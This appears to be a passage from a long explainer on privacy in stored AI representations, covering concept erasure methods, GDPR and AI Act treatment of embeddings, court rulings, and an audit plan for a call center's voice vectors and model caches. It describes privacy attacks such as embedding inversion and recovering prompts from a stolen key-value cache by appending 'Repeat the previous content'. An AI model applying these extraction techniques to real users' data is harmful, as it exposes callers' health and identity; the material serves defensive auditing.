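The difference is 0.6(m₁ − m₀). Hiding the tube from linear probes across all patients, as LEACE does, requires this difference to be zero. Then m₁ = m₀, so a linear probe can't detect the collapsed lung either. Any erasure that keeps the diagnosis readable must therefore leave the tube partly predictable, either across all patients or among patients with the same diagnosis.

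LEACE can therefore remove too much and too little at the same time. In the X-ray experiment, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the erased embeddings did worse overall than guessing from the diagnosis alone. He and colleagues propose a variant that equalizes the averages separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the task accuracy LEACE had lost while keeping the leak within a margin they had set in advance. The variant doesn't try to hide what the diagnosis itself implies about the tube.

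The experiments used images, but the proof applies to vectors of any kind. A clinic that wants to sort messages by illness while hiding patients' ages faces the same conflict, because kidney failure is more common among older people. Similarly, a speech recognizer that uses accent to identify vowels may make more mistakes for some speakers if it can't recognize their accents.

### A removal that held

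In 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described erasure against nonlinear attackers as largely an open problem. The strongest evidence of progress comes from Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Their method, Obliviator, uses a measure of dependence called HSIC. It adds up the squared covariances between many smooth functions of the representation Z and functions of the attribute S. With suitable functions, HSIC is zero only if Z and S are completely independent. In simplified form, Obliviator minimizes

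HSIC(Z, S) − HSIC(Z, Y)

where Y is the task label. It does this gradually. An encoder removes some of the dependence on the attribute, then a second step rearranges the result so that information useful for the task is easier to preserve in the next round.

The researchers tried to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies and race from its representations of tweets, where the race labels stood for African-American or Standard American English. They then trained several nonlinear attackers to recover the erased information and reported the most accurate one. When the erasure method was Obliviator, that attacker's accuracy was close to that of always guessing the most common group. With the best of the earlier methods, attackers remained 8 to 14 percentage points above that baseline.

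With access to the task labels, Obliviator left the tweets' sentiment almost as easy to predict as before. Without them, the loss in accuracy was more noticeable. Erasure also reduced accuracy less with representations from newer language models. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at predicting professions fell only mildly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between erasure and accuracy reflects associations in a particular model and not necessarily a link in the real world.

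That conclusion is too strong for the biographies. Women are more common in some professions than in others, so a representation that identified every profession perfectly would also reveal something about gender. Making the representation completely independent of gender must therefore remove some information about professions. A better model can only reduce the loss beyond that minimum.

The result is compatible with the conjecture by Belrose and colleagues that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation. Their argument concerns the worst case, in which the data hold the attribute in encrypted form. Obliviator searches for smooth relationships, which an encrypted attribute needn't have. Its success suggests that BERT doesn't store gender in such a complicated way, but there could still be a trace that none of the attackers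 found.

The test procedure also favors the defense somewhat. The researchers continued the erasure until their attackers' accuracy was close to the baseline, so they used the same attackers to decide when to stop and to judge whether the method had worked. A stronger attacker that wasn't used to decide when to stop would be a harder test. They also considered only one attribute at a time and altered only the final representation, so an intruder with access to an earlier layer's hidden states could bypass the erasure.

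*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) makes a related criticism, that earlier nonlinear methods leave it unclear whether an attribute is gone or just harder to recover. It proposes an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds the representation) with a mathematical guarantee of erasure. But the guarantee depends on conditions about the whole population, and a service can fit and test its eraser only on a sample.

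## How data protection law treats stored representations

Erasure and voice anonymization usually leave some trace of a person. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a stored vector is still anonymous if the chance of identifying that person is insignificant, even if it isn't zero. Otherwise, the company needs a legal ground to keep the vector and has to respect the person's rights, such as access and deletion. The hardest cases arise when one company knows whose vector it is and another has only the numbers.

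### Personal, pseudonymous and biometric data

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an "identified or identifiable" person. The embedding of "My mum drives me to dialysis on Tuesdays" relates to the writer, because it retains a fact about their health, and also to the writer's mother. This is true even though nobody can read the information directly from the numbers. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, explain that information can relate to a person even if revealing the link takes further processing.

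A person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a given context and so treated differently. One of the EDPB's examples is "the one with the northern accent".

Data are pseudonymized if nobody can attribute them to a person without additional information, which the holder keeps separately and protects. A clinic that replaces patients' names with random codes and locks away the list matching codes to names has pseudonymized its records.

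Under the GDPR, biometric data are data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. They fall into the special categories only when a company processes them to uniquely identify someone. The special categories also include health data and data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs. Companies may process data in these categories only under a specific exception, such as explicit consent.

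A voiceprint that a call center uses to verify callers is clearly special category data. The status of hidden states that a company keeps for transcription is less certain, because they may identify speakers almost as well but the company doesn't use them for that. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants call voice data "inherently biometric", which is hard to reconcile with a legal definition of biometric data that depends on technical processing.

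### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under the GDPR's preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the data's holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. The EU's Court of Justice excludes means that the law prohibits or that are impossible in practice, for example because they would take disproportionate effort.

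The EDPB interprets the exclusions narrowly. A contract that forbids a customer to identify people doesn't count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also cautions against relying on a company's lack of motive, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. If a company lacks the skill to identify people but could easily hire someone who has it, hiring that person counts as a likely means of identification. Identification by rogue employees or criminals may count too, depending on how well the holder protects the data.

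The EDPB considers the time and cost of most known techniques manageable, although the additional information they need can be harder to find. Training the vec2text attack takes a few days of computing, which is unlikely to count as disproportionate effort.

In 2014, the EDPB's predecessor named three risks that anonymization has to address: singling out, linkability and inference, which means deducing an attribute with significant probability. Vauquier and colleagues proposed measures for the first two in anonymized speech. The 2026 draft turns all three risks into tests, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data are anonymous if they pass all three tests; otherwise they need further analysis, which may still show that nobody is identifiable.

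An embedding will almost always fail the first test, because two inputs rarely produce the same several hundred numbers. Voice embeddings also do badly on the second, because a person's voice stays similar across recordings and speaker embeddings are designed to exploit this. The EDPB expects data to pass the second test if they are not recorded elsewhere and are not correlated with similar information about the same person. A temporary physical state, such as a raised pulse, would be harder to link.

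An inference fails the third test only if it concerns a specific person, could affect their rights or interests, and relies on the data instead of general knowledge. One way to check the last condition is to produce the data with and without that person's records and see whether the inference still works. This comparison serves the same purpose as a baseline in an attribute-inference experiment. If a classifier detects kidney failure from a stored vector much more reliably than from general statistics, the inference relies on the vector.

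Average error rates can't establish that a collection of vectors is anonymous, because the EDPB requires the risk of identification to be insignificant for everyone in the dataset. The collection fails this standard if an attack identifies even one person and the attacker can tell which guess is right. The tests at strict thresholds are therefore more relevant than the equal error rate.

Data can also stop being anonymous as attacks improve. A company that had relied on the official 2024 result for the VoicePrivacy Challenge system T10-2 would have needed to reconsider whether its data was anonymous after the later attacks.

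"Voice anonymization" is a technical term that doesn't settle the legal status of the output. The EDPB tells companies not to call data anonymous if people remain identifiable. Tomashenko and colleagues consider preserving emotion generally compatible with the GDPR, provided nobody can link it to the speaker and it reveals no sensitive health information. They are speech researchers, not regulators, and their first condition is hard to meet because attacks have improved so much recently.

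### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

Lawyers have long disagreed about when data count as personal. On the absolute view, data are personal for everyone as long as anyone can identify the person, while on the relative view, the answer depends on each holder's own means of identifying the person.

The Court of Justice addressed the dispute in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It labeled each comment with a random 33-digit code and passed 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could connect the codes to names. People filed five complaints that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte might receive their comments.

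The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argued that pseudonymized data are always personal because the identifying information still exists. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), backed by the European Commission, argued that whether people could be identified from the data had to be judged separately for each organization. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) supported the EDPS and warned that the SRB's approach would let an organization remove data from the law's scope by handing them to an outside company.

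The Court of Justice rejected the view that pseudonymized data are personal for everyone, reasoning that this would leave the test of likely means with no practical effect. A company that can't identify anyone also can't carry out duties such as informing the people concerned. The comments could therefore be non-personal for Deloitte if it could not undo the protective measures and if those measures actually prevented it from identifying who wrote the comments in other ways, such as cross-checking with other data.

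The ruling also limits what organizations gain from the relative view. The SRB should have named Deloitte as a possible recipient, because the duty to name recipients arises when an organization collects data, and the SRB could identify the commenters at that point. If a recipient passes the data on to someone who may have reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for that transfer and for what the new recipient does with them. The Court also held that expressing personal opinions was enough for the comments to relate to the people who wrote them.

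The Court didn't decide whether Deloitte could have identified anyone. It sent the case back to the lower court, and both sides then withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. The Court's interpretation still stands. It concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but courts must interpret the matching GDPR terms the same way.

### A vendor that receives embeddings without names

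Suppose a clinic turns patients' messages and phone calls into embeddings, replaces the names with random codes and sends the vectors to a vendor. The Court's ruling and the EDPB's draft suggest the following results.

| What the vendor does | Whose means of identification count | Likely status for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the vectors on the clinic's instructions | The clinic's | Personal |
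| Uses them for its own research and can't realistically identify anyone | The vendor's | Anonymous |
| Uses them for its own research and can match them to other data | The vendor's | Personal |
| Passes them to a company that can identify patients | The vendor's and the recipient's | Personal |

Many commercial database services act on another company's instructions, which makes them processors under the GDPR. The EDPB takes the perspective of the company giving the instructions when it judges whether a processor's data is personal. Otherwise, it argues, organizations could avoid the law by outsourcing.

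The Court did not explicitly say this. The EDPS had pointed out that Deloitte worked under a contract with the SRB, yet the Court considered whether the comments might be non-personal for Deloitte. But the Court referred to processing under Deloitte's own control, so the EDPB's reading remains possible. A vendor could contest that reading, but treating the vectors as personal is safer until a court decides.

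A vendor that uses the vectors for its own purposes has to meet the Court's two conditions. Removing names from the labels achieves little if the vectors still contain the words. Nikolaou and colleagues rebuilt prompts exactly from the hidden states at every position, so a vendor with those states and the model could recover any name a patient had typed. A single embedding of a long message is much harder to invert, and if the message also contains nothing distinctive, the vendor has a better case that the patient cannot be identified.

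Voice embeddings are especially vulnerable to cross-checking, because a vendor with the same speaker model could process public recordings of named people and look for the closest matches. Whether or not the vendor can identify patients, the vectors remain personal data for the clinic as long as the clinic can connect them to patients. The clinic also has to tell patients about the vendor, or at least about that type of recipient, when it collects their data.

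### Guidance and reform since the ruling

The EDPB's anonymization guidelines are not yet final. They were open for comment until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Separate guidelines on pseudonymization, published in draft in January 2025, also need to take account of the ruling.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal for an organization that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It also wouldn't become personal for that organization merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The first part resembles the ruling, but the second is hard to reconcile with it, because the Court said that data an organization makes available to someone who can identify people are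 indirectly personal for that organization too.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the Digital Omnibus proposal to revise the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted the definition to say what personal data are instead of what they are not. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymized data stop being personal. A draft compromise among the member states dropped both proposals in February 2026. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), while Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026) argued that dropping them undermined the aim of simplifying the rules.

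The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymization. Negotiations on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyzes more than 1,000 privacy amendments proposed by its members. The existing definition therefore still applies as of December 2026.

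### A trained model is a separate question

Whether a trained model contains personal data depends on what its weights retain about the people in its training data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into statistical relationships, which in the authority's view no longer contain information about individuals. On this view, people could exercise their data protection rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

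Critics object that models memorize some of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2. Hamburg's data protection authority considered such attacks generally too laborious to count as a means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, but the effort required depends on the model and on how attacks develop.

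The EDPB took a more cautious view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, and that authorities have to assess each model individually. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract training data about a person from it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident.

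Neither document supports a company in treating its users' vectors as anonymous. A model could be anonymous even if the representations it computes for users are personal data. Training mixes text from a huge number of people, so it can be unclear whether the weights retain anything about one of them, but a stored embedding or key-value cache comes from a particular input, often linked to an account. Under Hamburg's argument, people keep their rights over their inputs.

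Weight updates in federated learning are changes to a model, but each one comes from a single user's speech. An update is probably personal data if the server knows which device sent it and it reveals the user's age or accent. Once the server has combined updates from many users, the result is closer to an ordinary trained model.

### When an inference becomes sensitive data

The Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), it held that publishing the name of someone's partner can amount to processing data about sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even if the medicine was only probably for the customer.

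In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that the protection applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company did not mean to obtain it. A chatbot provider that labels a user as Asian because of the food they discuss could therefore be processing data about ethnic origin even if the label is wrong.

It is less clear whether a company processes sensitive data merely by keeping a vector from which someone could infer it. The embedding of the dialysis sentence is a fairly easy case, because the sentence itself reveals an illness. But a recording of small talk may contain signs of Parkinson's disease that only a trained classifier can detect. If the possibility of such an inference were enough, almost every stored voice would be health data. The GDPR's preamble suggests otherwise for photographs, which do not automatically count as special-category data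 even though they often show a person's ethnic origin. The rulings on inferred data don't settle how likely or how easy an inference has to be for the stored data to count as sensitive.

### Emotion and biometric categories under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose. A product that uses a speech encoder's hidden states to detect anger is an emotion recognition system, but the encoder itself isn't one just because a probe can find anger in those states. The Act also defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, since the data don't have to allow unique identification. Voice features too coarse to identify a speaker on their own can therefore count as biometric data, as long as they are personal data.

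| Use | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Categorizing individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Prohibited, with an exception for labeling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets | Since February 2, 2025 |
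| Permitted emotion recognition and biometric categorization | Users of the system must inform the people exposed to it, with exceptions for law enforcement | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Permitted emotion recognition, and categorization by sensitive or protected attributes | High-risk duties, such as risk management and human oversight | Originally August 2, 2026 |

The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 at the latest. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the simplification measures in June 2026, so these duties probably don't apply yet.

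The Act's prohibitions leave out much of what voices reveal. The prohibition on biometric categorization doesn't list health, age or sex. It doesn't mention accent or national origin either, so whether an accent classifier infers "race" is open to argument. The preamble also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the emotions the Act covers.

The Commission's nonbinding guidelines of February 2025 also distinguish speech from text. Under them, an employer who uses voice analysis to detect anger in call center staff breaks the rule, but detecting emotion from the content of written messages falls outside it because the words aren't biometric data. The GDPR still applies to the messages.

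### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 takes a different approach from the GDPR. It lists voiceprints among the identifiers it protects, along with fingerprints and scans of face geometry. A company must give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless, or for their actual damages if these are higher. The law doesn't cover embeddings of written text.

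The statute doesn't define "voiceprint", so courts must decide which voice features qualify. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer alleged that an automated drive-through analyzed features such as pitch, volume and duration. A federal judge found it plausible that McDonald's had collected a voiceprint and allowed the central claim to proceed.

In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the biometric privacy law at issue protects only data that can identify someone. Facebook had computed numerical "face signatures" from photographs that included people without accounts, and the evidence showed that the signatures could not identify those people. A company storing voice vectors could make the same argument, but the evidence that even general speech models retain enough information to recognize a speaker would count against it.

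In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in December 2025, the plaintiff alleges that the company's meeting assistant collected voiceprints from participants without the required notice and consent. Software can use voice vectors to separate "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" without learning either person's name. Such vectors may not be voiceprints under *Zellmer* if they can't identify anyone, but they may still be personal data under the EDPB's approach because they distinguish one speaker from another.

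## What a privacy audit of representations has to test

The legal status of a stored vector depends partly on what its holder could realistically learn from it. A company can investigate this with a privacy audit, in which it attacks its own stored representations. It has to choose the attacks and the test data, and decide in advance which results would make it change the system.

### An audit of sound embeddings

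Smart speakers and wearables can recognize sounds such as alarms, breaking glass and coughs. Some send an embedding to the cloud instead of the audio, on the assumption that this is safer. But if somebody is talking when the glass breaks, the embedding also reflects their voice. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2027) tested four widely used models for this kind of leak.

The audit used 100 two-second speech clips from five people, three men and two women. For each model, Chhaglani trained a linear classifier on one clip per person and tested how well it identified the speaker in 25 others, five per person. This was repeated ten times with different clips. A second classifier, trained on three-quarters of the clips, predicted gender. The table gives accuracy in percent, with each class weighted equally.

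| Model | Numbers per embedding | Speaker (guessing: 20) | Gender (guessing: 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 512 | 72 | 100 |
| PANNs | 2,048 | 52 | 83 |
| AST | 768 | 51 | 88 |
| YAMNet | 1,024 | 43 | 73 |

CLAP leaked the most even though its embeddings are the smallest, so embedding size is a poor guide to how much information leaks.

Chhaglani also measured how strongly each model's embeddings correlate with those of a speaker-recognition network. CLAP again had the highest average correlation, at 0.73, and YAMNet the lowest, at 0.65. These figures are high partly because the method searches for the best-matching combinations of ten numbers on each side. With only 100 clips, it would produce correlations of about 0.4 even between unrelated vectors.

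The audit shows that the embeddings contain information that distinguishes these five people, but that information may not come only from their voices. The clips are from Common Voice, whose volunteers usually record on their own devices, and a model built to recognize background sounds may pick up the room and the microphone. The gender test is even weaker because the same five people appear in its training and test clips, so the classifier may have recognized them instead of their gender. Chhaglani acknowledges this problem and describes the study as an initial audit. The results give a developer some reason to prefer YAMNet to CLAP, but none to choose between PANNs and AST on speaker identity.

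### Other audits and official guidance

The US standards agency NIST has audited systems that disguise voices. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) found that every system leaked some identity information. With the best system, matching speakers worked only slightly better than guessing. With the worst, the right person was among the top 50 matches 45% of the time. An audit that reports such a figure must also say how many people were searched, because 50 names picked at random would include the right person 50% of the time if there were 100 people, but only 0.5% of the time if there were 10,000.

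Germany's data protection authorities discuss stored embeddings in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Datenschutzrechtliche Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), which covers systems that search a company's documents and pass the results to a language model. The guidance says that people's rights to access, correct and delete their data extend to the vector database, and it expects companies to check whether turning a document into embeddings still serves the purpose for which they collected it. The authorities concede that nobody can trace exactly what an embedding means, which is a good reason to test embeddings, but they don't describe how to test what embeddings reveal.

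The EDPS (2025) advises EU institutions buying AI systems to ask the provider how it tested the system, on what data and with what results, including error rates for different groups. Buyers could also ask for the results of privacy attacks. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymization, companies should document their tests of supposedly anonymous data and keep the records.

### What a call center stores

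Suppose a caller tells a patient transport service's call center, "My mum drives me to dialysis on Tuesdays, but she's away this week." A speech encoder turns the recording into hidden states. The system uses them to write a transcript and averages them into one vector per call so that staff can search for calls that sound similar. A language model then summarizes the transcript, and the model's provider keeps the key-value cache for a while.

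The table sets out an audit plan for this service. The retention periods and the results that require action are examples, not legal limits.

| Stored item | Holder and retention | What matters most | Attacker to simulate | Result that requires action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Call center, 30 days | Voice, illness, mood | Employee who has an audio model profile callers | Anyone without permission can open a recording |
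| Encoder's hidden states | Speech vendor, deleted after the call | Voice and words | Vendor engineer who trains a decoder | Any states remain in logs or backups |
| Averaged voice vector | Database vendor, one year | Identity, accent, signs of illness | Vendor with the same encoder and public recordings of named people | One confident, correct match, or illness predicted better than chance |
| Transcript | Call center, one year | Illness, family, address | Employee who asks a chatbot about callers | Names or addresses survive redaction |
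| Key-value cache | Language model provider, 24 hours | Everything in the transcript | Intruder with a copy, or another customer | Any planted name comes back |

The recording and the transcript contain personal information, so the audit should focus on who can open them and whether the service deletes them on time. Simulated profiling, like the tests by Wang and colleagues, can still show what an employee could learn about the caller beyond what was said. The averaged vector needs the most testing, because nobody can tell what it contains by looking at it.

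*Shadow in the Cache* describes three attacks on the cache that an auditor could use. One uses the model's weights to calculate the input from the cached numbers. Another runs candidate inputs through the model until their cache entries match the stolen ones. The third adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and lets the model continue. An auditor should also try these attacks on partial copies of the cache. Fu and colleagues note that the cache from a single layer is enough to recover a prompt.

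Planted names can also reveal whether a cache leaks text from outside the segment it saved. Most caches reuse only the opening of a prompt, but some systems also reuse the states of a document that appeared in the middle of one. Those states may already contain information from the text before the document. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports a test of 100 family names, each placed before the document and outside the saved segment. The system reproduced 35 of them when it reused the segment. The developers now compute reusable caches from the document alone. The call center could run the same test by putting invented caller names before its booking rules.

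### Choosing the data and the attacks

The auditor should export vectors from the database instead of computing new ones, because databases often store compressed versions. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which studies tampering rather than privacy, shows how much compression can change a vector. It compares several formats, from half-precision numbers to binary codes. Rounding errors were large with binary codes and with product quantization, which replaces groups of numbers with codebook entries. A tampering check that allowed for errors that large would have let an attacker manipulate the results of almost every query. A privacy test on the original vectors may therefore give a misleading result for the compressed ones, and the auditor has to test both versions if the database keeps them.

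How the system combines hidden states also affects what attackers can recover. In the hospital-summary experiment, they recovered more from the average of all tokens' hidden states than from the final token's, so testing one vector can't replace testing the other.

To test whether an attack can infer illness or accent, the auditor should train it on some callers and test it on others. Olijslager and colleagues split their speakers this way, with 8,967 for training, 1,121 for validation and 1,121 for testing. To test identification, the auditor should also use callers who are new to the attack's training data, but give the attacker reference recordings of them from other calls. Those calls should come from different days and, if possible, different phones, so that the attack can't succeed just by matching the line or the background noise.

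The auditor should use both linear and nonlinear attacks, since a linear probe alone can miss a leak. For identification, a speaker-verification network tested at strict thresholds is more informative than either. The EDPB also mentions AI agents built to combine several techniques, and expects agents to make attacks faster and cheaper. An auditor could give such an agent the exported vectors and check what personal information it can recover.

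A privacy audit should measure what a voice vector adds to the information an attacker already has. Suppose half the callers in a test have kidney disease, and a classifier detects it with 85% accuracy from the transcript, 60% from the vector and 85% from both together. The vector adds nothing measurable for an employee who can read the transcript, but a database vendor who has only the vector can still guess better than the 50% expected by chance.

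Averages can hide the callers who are most exposed. The audit should report how many individuals the attack identifies repeatedly, and how well it works on each group and on people with rare combinations of attributes. Public datasets may be too small or too narrow for this. Olijslager and colleagues left out the 39% of Common Voice speakers whose gender was undefined, non-binary or transgender, so their results don't cover these speakers. Only about 5% of the remaining speakers were seniors. If the test set had the same share, it would include about 60 seniors, and a 50% success rate among them would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

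The service needs to repeat the audit whenever it changes the encoder, the averaging method or the storage format. After an encoder update, the database may contain vectors from both the old and new encoders, and both need testing. The EDPB also recommends periodic reassessment and safety margins, because attackers can become more capable and gain access to more outside data while the stored vectors stay the same.

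### How many callers a test needs

A test with too few callers can miss a real leak. If an attack has accuracy p on n independent recordings, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With five equally common classes, guessing is right 20% of the time (p = 0.2). The margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points with 2,500 recordings and 5.5 points with 200. An accuracy of 24% would therefore be clear evidence of a leak in the larger test but could easily be luck in the smaller one.

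Recordings of the same person are not independent, however. If an attack gets one of a caller's recordings right, it will probably get others right too. Suppose each caller contributes m recordings, and the correlation between successes on two recordings of the same caller is ρ. The effective sample size is then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 and an accuracy near 20%.

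| Recordings | Callers | Margin if independent | Margin with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | ±5.5 points | ±10.7 points |
| 2,500 | 25 | ±1.6 points | ±8.7 points |
| 2,500 | 250 | ±1.6 points | ±3.0 points |

Adding callers therefore helps much more than adding calls from the same people. The auditor doesn't know ρ in advance, but can draw whole callers at random, with replacement, recalculate the accuracy, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of these accuracies gives the margin of error, although this estimate is unreliable with only a few callers.

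The auditor should also decide how small a leak the test has to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an attack that is right 23% of the time instead of 20%, the test needs about 1,400 independent recordings. With ten recordings per caller and the same correlation, it needs about 5,300 recordings from 530 callers.

Running many tests can produce false positives. Testing five stored items for six attributes with two attackers takes 60 tests. Even if nothing leaked, one or two would probably score above the margin by luck. Repeating the apparent successes with new callers would help separate real leaks from chance results.

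### When every attack fails

An attack may fail to recover an attribute from stored vectors only because the attack doesn't work. The auditor can check this by running it on data known to contain the attribute, such as the original recordings or vectors with an artificial marker added. If it fails there too, its failure on the stored vectors is not evidence that the attribute is absent.

Testing with a working attack still leaves some uncertainty. If the attack identifies none of 300 randomly chosen callers, its true success rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be 1,000 people in a database of 100,000. Identifying no one in a larger sample would lower this limit, but only for the same attack with the same training data and reference recordings. It would not rule out a better attack, such as those that later defeated the leading voice anonymization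 systems.

The audit should therefore list the attackers it tried and what each had access to, instead of certifying that the vectors are safe. The EDPB's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), an expert report that doesn't state the board's official position, treats metrics mainly as early warnings to investigate when they pass a threshold. A bad result should trigger action and is stronger evidence than a good one.

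### Keeping less

Deleting a vector protects the caller against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no test can cover. It also limits how many recordings an attacker can combine. A dialysis patient who calls every week has about four vectors in the database if the call center keeps them for 30 days, and 52 if it keeps them for a year. The EDPB's voice assistant guidelines tell companies to ask whether they still need the voice data once they have a transcript. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, ordinary deletion schedules work for vector databases because each entry can be found and removed. The call center would also have to delete copies in logs and backups.

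Access controls reduce the number of possible attackers, but the EDPB says they are not enough by themselves to make data anonymous. One such control, restricting each cache to one user, prevents other users from probing it, but according to *CachePrune* it also greatly reduces reuse and takes more memory.

Encryption helps if someone steals a disk, but searching encrypted vectors is difficult. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports that no industrial system yet keeps embeddings encrypted during queries. One academic method distorted the rankings so much that it had to retrieve at least 108 to 571 candidates to find the ten best matches reliably. Even a system that kept the vectors encrypted could leak information through its search results. In *More Than You Expect!* (2026), the server sees only which record numbers each query returns. If the same records keep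 appearing together, an attacker who knows what a few of them are about can infer the topics of the rest. In the call center, an attacker who knew of a few dialysis calls could identify many others.

Processing voices on the user's device avoids collecting them centrally. The EDPB recommends creating, storing and matching voiceprints only on the device. Local processing suits a phone's voice assistant better than a call center, whose callers may use landlines. It helps much less if the device uploads an embedding, the arrangement Chhaglani tested.

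The call center's best option may be to stop storing voice vectors. It could run its usual searches on the transcripts alone and check whether staff still find the calls they need. If they do, the vectors expose callers' voices for almost no benefit, and the call center can delete them without waiting for an attack to succeed. If staff need to find distressed callers by tone of voice, the call center could store a short-lived distress label instead of the vector. That label would still be sensitive, but it would reveal much less about who was calling.
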